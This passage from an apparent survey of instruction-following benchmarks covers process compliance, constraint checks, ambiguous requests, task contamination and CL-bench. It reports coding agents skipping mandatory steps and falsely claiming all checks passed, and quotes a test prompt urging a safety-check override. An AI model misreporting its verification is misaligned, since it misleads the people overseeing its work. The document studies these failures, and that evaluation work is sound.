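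The behavior was often easy to change. When Shin removed the batch tools in a test of three models, the average share of files the models opened individually rose from 0% to 74.7%. In another test, one correction during the session led to compliance in all 30 cases.

People who read only the models' text could hardly tell what had happened. The majority of nine raters didn't correctly identify any of the 15 sessions in which the model had followed the procedure. Judge models given the same text were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing.

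Shin also offers a proof that nobody can detect the gap from text alone. But Shin defines the gap as the part of a model's behavior that its text doesn't predict, and assumes that it is independent of the text, so the conclusion follows almost by definition. Real reports can contain clues. For example, Shin planted errors in the files, and a report that doesn't mention them suggests that the model didn't read carefully. The advice to check the logs is still sound, because they record what a reader of the text has to guess.

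### The case for narrow checks

Narrow checks are easy to run and repeatable, which is why Zhou and colleagues chose them for IFEval. Zhou and Shbita compared six benchmarks and rated only IFEval as objective and reproducible. On ComplexBench, which relies partly on a judge model, scores for the same answers varied by up to 2% when the judge graded them again.

A failed check is also easy to interpret. For example, an answer that fails a ban on commas contains a comma. Judgments about broader requests can be harder to interpret. One ComplexBench prompt tells the model to answer questions about classical Chinese literature and to reply to questions about other books that it is "still learning about this question". If the model gives that reply to a question about the classics, it may have misapplied the rule or not known the answer.

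IFEval does not claim to test everything a user wants. It acknowledges that very few instructions are fully verifiable, and plans to make the prompts more like real applications. It works well as one measure among several. A developer who also tracked AlpacaEval, for instance, would have noticed that score drop after training on constraint checks. The criticisms apply mainly to treating a constraint score as a measure of instruction following in general.

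Newer constraint benchmarks close few of these gaps. IFBench has different constraints and IFEval++ has more versions of each prompt, but both check only the constraints. InFoBench checks the task itself better, because some of its yes/no questions are about whether the answer contains what the user requested. Vasileva's evaluation included contradictory prompts only to make sure no answer could pass, so a model got no credit for pointing out the contradiction.

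Tests of agents have made more progress on instructions about method. *OctoBench* (2026) records everything a coding agent does, and a judge model checks the record against a list of constraints. This is very similar to measuring whether a model followed a user's procedure, which Shin later wrote that no earlier benchmark had done. *From Plan to Action* (2026) measures whether coding agents carry out the phases of a plan they were given, and in the right order.

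These tests find failures that can be missed by looking only at the final answer. *AgentLens* (2026) summarizes 32 reviews of coding agents' work. At least 15 of the reviews reported problems such as skipped steps, merged steps, or a failure to stop at a mandatory checkpoint. At least 10 found problems with verification, and in some of these the agent claimed that all checks had passed when they hadn't.

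Developers also write standing instructions for coding agents in files kept with a project. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) turned many of these instructions into scripts that check compliance and ran them on the changes agents submitted. The agents complied more often than not, but followed some instructions consistently and others almost never. This method is nearly as repeatable as IFEval and uses instructions from real projects. But it can only check what is visible in the submitted work, so it still can't tell whether an agent obeyed an instruction to read every file first.

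### Do any tests check what an ambiguous request meant?

An answer can comply literally with a request and still not give the user what they wanted. It can say too little, as with a one-letter answer to a prompt about a story. It can also serve the wrong goal, as with the television question, where a user would rather hear about the mistake than get one of the four options. In both cases it is easy to tell what the user meant. Ambiguous requests are harder because they have more than one reasonable interpretation. IFEval can't test how models handle them, since its programs can only check constraints with a fixed meaning.

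*AM-Bench* (2026) starts with fully specified tasks for agents and makes six versions of each, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. It scores completion and compliance separately. Unclear goals made agents less likely to complete the task. When the constraints were unclear, agents mostly still completed it but were more likely to do something the user hadn't wanted, which a completion score alone would not show.

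*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) examines the same problem in the maintenance of software systems, where a wrong guess can do damage. It varies how clearly a request identifies its target and records whether the agent picks the wrong one, does more than it should or asks for clarification. Agents mostly acted on the wrong target when the request didn't identify it clearly. Cues about how much damage an action could cause had little effect on their behavior.

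Even recent models do much worse when a request leaves details unstated. In *SynthDCB* (2026), a test of how well models control devices, Astra's success rate fell by 36.3 percentage points, from about 81% to 45%, when implicit requests replaced ones written from a template. Its accuracy on the answers it had to report fell by only 14.4 points, so it still did part of what the user wanted. Informal wording that kept all the details reduced performance less than leaving details out.

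All three benchmarks define what the user meant by comparing the vague request with a complete version or a fixed correct action. This makes the scoring objective, but it can be unfair to the model, because if the missing detail could reasonably have been something else, a sensible guess that differs from the reference counts as a failure. Many real users also have no complete version in mind and only find out what they want when they see a first attempt.

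*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tests interpretation more directly by having models follow building instructions from two speakers, who both sometimes leave out details. With the pragmatic speaker, a model can fill in the gaps from context, and GPT, Claude and Gemini models did so 98%, 92.4% and 88.8% of the time. The literal speaker means nothing beyond the words, so this kind of inference often leads to mistakes. The models had more trouble adjusting to this speaker and still leaned toward what seemed plausible in context, though their actions became less consistent.

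## Is generalization to unfamiliar tasks still measured?

Researchers still test models on unfamiliar rules and documents, but rarely on whole types of task that the models weren't trained on. Testers can call a task held out only if they know what the model was trained on. Wei and colleagues chose every dataset in FLAN's instruction tuning, but Wang and colleagues couldn't rule out that InstructGPT had been trained on some of their test tasks.

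### Task contamination

*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) distinguishes test-data contamination, in which the training data contains the test questions and their answers, from task contamination, in which it contains other solved examples of the same task. With task contamination, the test isn't zero-shot even if every question is new. FLAN's developers had guarded against both, at least during instruction tuning, by withholding whole task clusters.

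Li and Flanigan looked for contamination by comparing when datasets were released with when models' training data was collected. They tested 12 models, from GPT-3 to Vicuna, on 16 classification datasets. Nine of these came out before 2021, including RTE and CB, two of the inference datasets that T0's developers had held out. They checked whether each model beat a baseline that always gives the most common label on each dataset. Models did so significantly more often on datasets released before their training data was collected. On newer datasets with no sign of contamination, models rarely beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin.

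The newer datasets might be harder. Li and Flanigan found no correlation between a dataset's release year and the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on it, but this doesn't fully rule that out, since a task can be easy to learn from many examples and still hard to do from a description. Their comparison of two versions of GPT-3 is stronger evidence. From text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002, average scores rose on the datasets from before 2021 and fell on the later ones, whereas a general improvement in following instructions should have raised both.

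Direct evidence was harder to find. Vicuna's tuning data contained 33 examples of the RTE task, and Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher on RTE than LLaMA, the model it was tuned from. But Alpaca, another tuned LLaMA, gained 24.2 points on a dataset called CREPE with no examples of that task in its tuning data, so gains of this size can have other causes. Testing a model may also cause contamination. GPT-3 models did surprisingly well on FOMC, a dataset from 2023, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI had trained on the inputs that FOMC's creators sent to GPT-3 during their experiments.

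### How the test tasks became training data

T0++ had already trained on some of T0's test tasks. In October 2022, Google researchers went much further with the Flan 2022 collection, which they used to train Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM. It merged the data behind FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions and added reasoning, dialogue and programming tasks. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) counts 1,836 tasks in the collection, including 1,556 of the 1,613 it counts in Super-NaturalInstructions. Even if all 57 missing tasks came from that benchmark's English test set, more than half of the set's 119 tasks would still be in the training data.

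Natural language inference, once a held-out task, became one of the "Held-In" tasks, which measure how well a model does on tasks it was trained on. For held-out tests, Longpre and colleagues used MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks from BIG-bench. MMLU is a less demanding test of generalization than FLAN's held-out clusters because, although its questions were new, the training data contained many other multiple-choice questions.

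These are zero-shot scores for a 3-billion-parameter T5 after tuning on each collection:

| Training data | Held-in tasks | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan 2022 | 73.8 | 50.3 | 26.2 |
| Original FLAN data | 68.4 | 41.4 | 28.1 |
| P3, the source of T0's prompts | 70.5 | 46.1 | 26.0 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50.3 | 35.6 | 10.4 |

On BIG-Bench Hard, Longpre and colleagues' collection beat the others when the prompt included solved examples, but without them the original FLAN data did better by 1.9 points. They nevertheless write that their collection beat the others on every benchmark they tested.

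The study also varied the number of training tasks. Scores on held-in tasks, those used in training, peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell slightly, while MMLU scores kept rising up to the full collection for all but the smallest model. Adding tasks therefore still improved performance on questions outside the training data, as it had for FLAN and Tk-Instruct.

Developers then began to use instruction data earlier in training. Longpre and colleagues list GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model from 2022, among the models that mixed such data into pretraining. The OLMo models are the best-documented cases because the Allen Institute for AI publishes their training data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a mid-training stage, which follows the main pretraining run and uses a smaller selection of high-quality text. The pool for this stage contains 57.3 million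 documents from the Flan collection, totaling 17.0 billion tokens, whereas the original FLAN trained on fewer than two million examples.

The OLMo 2 team drew three mixes from this pool. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), Flan data made up 16.6% of the 50-billion-token mix, 16.7% of the 100-billion-token mix and 11.3% of the 300-billion-token mix. A later appendix to *OLMoE* (2024) describes a January 2025 model trained on the same 100-billion-token mix. *Olmo 3* (2025) continues the practice on a smaller scale, with 5.0 billion tokens of Flan data making up 5% of its mid-training mix.

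Walsh and colleagues removed any Flan document that shared at least 10% of its n-grams (short sequences of words) with an item from their evaluation tasks. This deals with test-data contamination but not task contamination. If a benchmark tests whether a model can tell that one sentence implies another, the filter removes copies of the benchmark's questions but leaves thousands of similar ones.

It isn't clear how much this raised OLMo 2's scores. In a trial, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.0 on MMLU when trained on a mix with instruction data, most of it from Flan, and 63.1 when trained on a mix without any. On 200 school mathematics problems, it scored 46.0 with the instruction data and 28.5 without it. But the two mixes also differed in other ways, such as how much code they contained.

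FLAN's comparison with an untuned model is hard to repeat with OLMo 2, because its "base" model was trained on millions of instructions before instruction tuning started. For most commercial models, outsiders can't check whether the same is true.

A developer can also prepare a model for a test without using any instruction data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method for selecting pretraining documents that resemble benchmark examples. The method trains a small classifier to recognize the most similar documents, then keeps the top-scoring 10% of the text. A search of that data for examples of the test task could find nothing, even though the benchmark guided the selection.

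### What happens when every model practises for the test?

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. They don't consider it cheating but argue that it makes comparisons between models misleading.

They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers' reports began to mention such practices. To compare models that had used the same amount of compute, they fitted this equation:

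A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, cₑ is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is random noise. θ, the number of interest, is the average lead of the newer models at equal compute.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. In a second experiment, they took only the older models and gave half of the comparison a head start by fine-tuning copies of them on this data. The table shows θ in percentage points:

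| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models against older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after all models practised | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice against the same models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after both groups practised further | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The newer models' lead disappeared after all models got the same practice through fine-tuning, and this practice alone gave older models an advantage of similar size. Models with more pretraining compute still scored higher, so the fine-tuning didn't simply make all models equal.

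Newer models probably didn't get most of their lead by memorizing test questions. On HellaSwag and on ARC, a set of school science questions, they had no clear advantage when the researchers took the most probable answer as the model's choice, as in rank classification. When the researchers listed the same answers as options and had the model pick one, the newer models had a large advantage. The questions hadn't changed, so the newer models must have been better at this format.

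In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Flan data may have given a model practice with multiple-choice tests. The researchers had filtered text about dangerous biology out of the model's pretraining data, and wanted to make sure that its low score on biology questions came from missing knowledge rather than unfamiliarity with the test format. Fine-tuning on 98,764 multiple-choice documents made little difference. The researchers concluded that the Flan data in the model's training had already given it "substantial implicit test task exposure".

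Even when models get equal practice, their scores can depend on the practice data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that accuracy on one mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16% depending on which data they used. Their alternative needs only one solved example. They train the model on that example by reinforcement learning, then have it answer the benchmark's questions repeatedly and reward it for agreeing with its most common answer to each question.

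They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several versions that other developers had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions' published lead over the base model, about 27 points on average, almost vanished. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, stayed ahead.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. But their method, a form of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, could also have taught the base model to reason better. They showed that the gains carried over to questions left out of this training, which makes memorization unlikely but doesn't show whether the model became more familiar with the task or better at reasoning.

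Letting every model practice a task before the test makes comparisons fairer because all of them are then familiar with it. FLAN's developers instead wanted the task to be unfamiliar. Scores after equal practice help judge what a model gained from pretraining, but they can't show how well it would handle a new kind of request from a description alone.

### A controlled test of instruction variety

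Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown training data by training a small model from scratch on an artificial task. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) did this with string rewriting in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*. Each instruction is a rule for replacing one sequence of letters with another, and the model must apply it to the first match in a longer string. For example, the rule "ab → c" changes "xabyab" to "xcyab".

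They trained small models on a million examples each, varied the number of rules those examples covered, and tested the models on rules that weren't in the training data. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, however many examples of each rule they were given, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a handful of examples per rule. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules, whereas Tk-Instruct's scores had risen gradually with the number of tasks.

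The kind of rule mattered too. Models trained only on letter sequences with one type of regular pattern, such as "abcabc", scored zero on less regular sequences. When the training data combined three types of pattern and contained enough rules, the models could also handle ordinary sequences.

In another version, some rules didn't apply to the string, and the correct response was to copy it unchanged. Models trained on only a few rules copied every string. If half the rules in a test didn't apply, such a model would score 50% without carrying out a single instruction. Zhang and colleagues saw the same failure when they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word. When trained on few instructions, it answered only the cases that needed no change correctly, and more variety in the instructions helped here too.

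The study gives clean evidence that variety in training can produce generalization, since nothing else in the training could explain the success. But all its rules are versions of one operation, so following a new rule is more like handling a new number in an IFEval constraint than switching from translation to inference. The threshold of 400 is therefore not a reliable guide for real instruction tuning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial setup may leave out important features of language. In 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues used a more realistic setting, but they varied the types of constraint in training rather than the tasks.

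### New rules explained in the prompt

Testers who don't know what a model trained on can still invent material that couldn't have been in its training data. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests "context learning", meaning learning new information from the prompt and applying it. The benchmark, from Tencent and Fudan University, has 1,899 tasks based on 500 documents or sets of documents. Experts invented some of the material, such as the laws of a fictional country or a new programming language. They also altered real material and used obscure or very recent sources.

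One prompt contains the documentation for an invented drone delivery system. An operator wants to send hazardous goods to Sector 4 with drone D-998 in gusting wind, and tells the model to skip the safety checks by calling "force_launch_override()". The documentation contains no such function and requires an airspace request before each flight. The model should refuse the override and write a permitted set of commands instead. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, but left out the airspace request and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four requirements.

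A judge model, GPT-5.1, checks each requirement, and the model solves a task only if it meets all of them. These are some of the results, as percentages of tasks solved:

| Model | All tasks | Applying specialist knowledge | Applying rule systems | Following procedures | Finding patterns in data or simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 23.7 | 23.8 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 23.7 | 19.0 | 22.6 | 15.1 |
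| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 21.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 15.5 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 8.0 |

The scores date from February 2026 and don't show what the best models can do now, because developers have released much stronger ones since. The scores also make the tested models look worse than they were. A task has 16.6 requirements on average, and a model that met each one 92% of the time, independently of the others, would meet them all, and so solve the task, only about a quarter of the time. People agreed with the judge's verdicts more than 90% of the time, but even a small error rate adds uncertainty when the scores are this low.

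The requirements seem mostly fair. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that 95.5% of the specification items it analyzed could be traced to the task or its documents, most of them to explicit statements, and that only 0.4% clearly couldn't. It also reports that twelve methods for improving the models' use of the documents brought limited gains over putting everything in the prompt.

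Dou and colleagues tested a model with the documents removed, a check that most tests of the FLAN era lacked. The model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so it could hardly ever guess the answer from the question or rely on what it had learned in training.

That check shows that the information was necessary, but CL-bench doesn't isolate the ability to follow a new description, because its tasks also require reasoning and the use of long documents. GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of the tasks on legal and regulatory rules, while most models solved less than 15% of those on invented mathematics. Both kinds of task supply explicit rules, so the difference probably has more to do with how hard the rules are to apply. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5.1's overall score only from 21.2% to 23.7%, so a lack of thinking time doesn't explain most of the failures. Dou and colleagues found that its errors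 included ignoring the documents, misusing them and breaking formatting instructions, often in the same answer.

CL-bench's tasks are also new in a different way from FLAN's. FLAN's test used ordinary sentences in a kind of task the model had not practised. CL-bench often takes a familiar kind of task, such as deciding a case from written laws or writing commands from software documentation, and adds invented facts and rules, such as the laws of a fictional country.

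Cipher tests come closer to isolating the effect of the instruction, because the same message must produce different answers under different rules. One such test, KOR-Bench Cipher, supplies the rules with each question. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a check for overlap between its 1,535 training tasks and a set of benchmarks that includes KOR-Bench Cipher. The check covered the rules as well as the questions, which is sensible because practice with the same rules would remove much of the novelty. But a wrong answer could still come from a slip in a long series of steps rather than from misunderstanding the rules.

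Invented material also stops being new once models train on it. CL-bench's data is public, so a later model may have trained on its fictional laws, and a higher score could then result from that training.

### What is left of the held-out task?

Research on agents still separates training tasks from test tasks. *GDPevo* (2026) tests whether agents improve with experience, using 24 groups of business tasks. Each group has five training tasks and five held-out test tasks in the same simulated company environment. Each training task teaches some of the rules, and the test tasks combine those rules in new ways. According to the paper, if a training task demonstrates the whole test procedure, an agent may improve just by copying it. If the training and test tasks have nothing in common, a lack of improvement doesn't show that the agent can't learn.

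GDPevo specifies what should carry over from training to test, which FLAN never did. But it measures much narrower generalization, from some work in one environment to similar work in the same environment. IFBench also partly tests generalization to unfamiliar tasks, since its held-out constraints are new, though the requests around them are usually ordinary. CL-bench still explains something new in the prompt, but it does not control what the model has been trained on.

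None of these replaces a broad set of short, easy tasks that a leading model hasn't been trained on. The reviewers of Super-NaturalInstructions checked that an average speaker of the language could do each task from its instructions. If a model could handle the vocabulary and still failed, a likely reason was that it hadn't used the instructions properly. CL-bench's experts spent about 20 hours on each set of documents and its tasks, and made them deliberately difficult, so a failure there has many more possible causes.

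A current version of the old test could use simple invented tasks, each with two definitions that require different answers to the same input. The best models might do well on it, but neither a high score on IFEval, whose tasks are familiar, nor a low score on CL-bench, whose tasks are hard for other reasons, would show whether they would.
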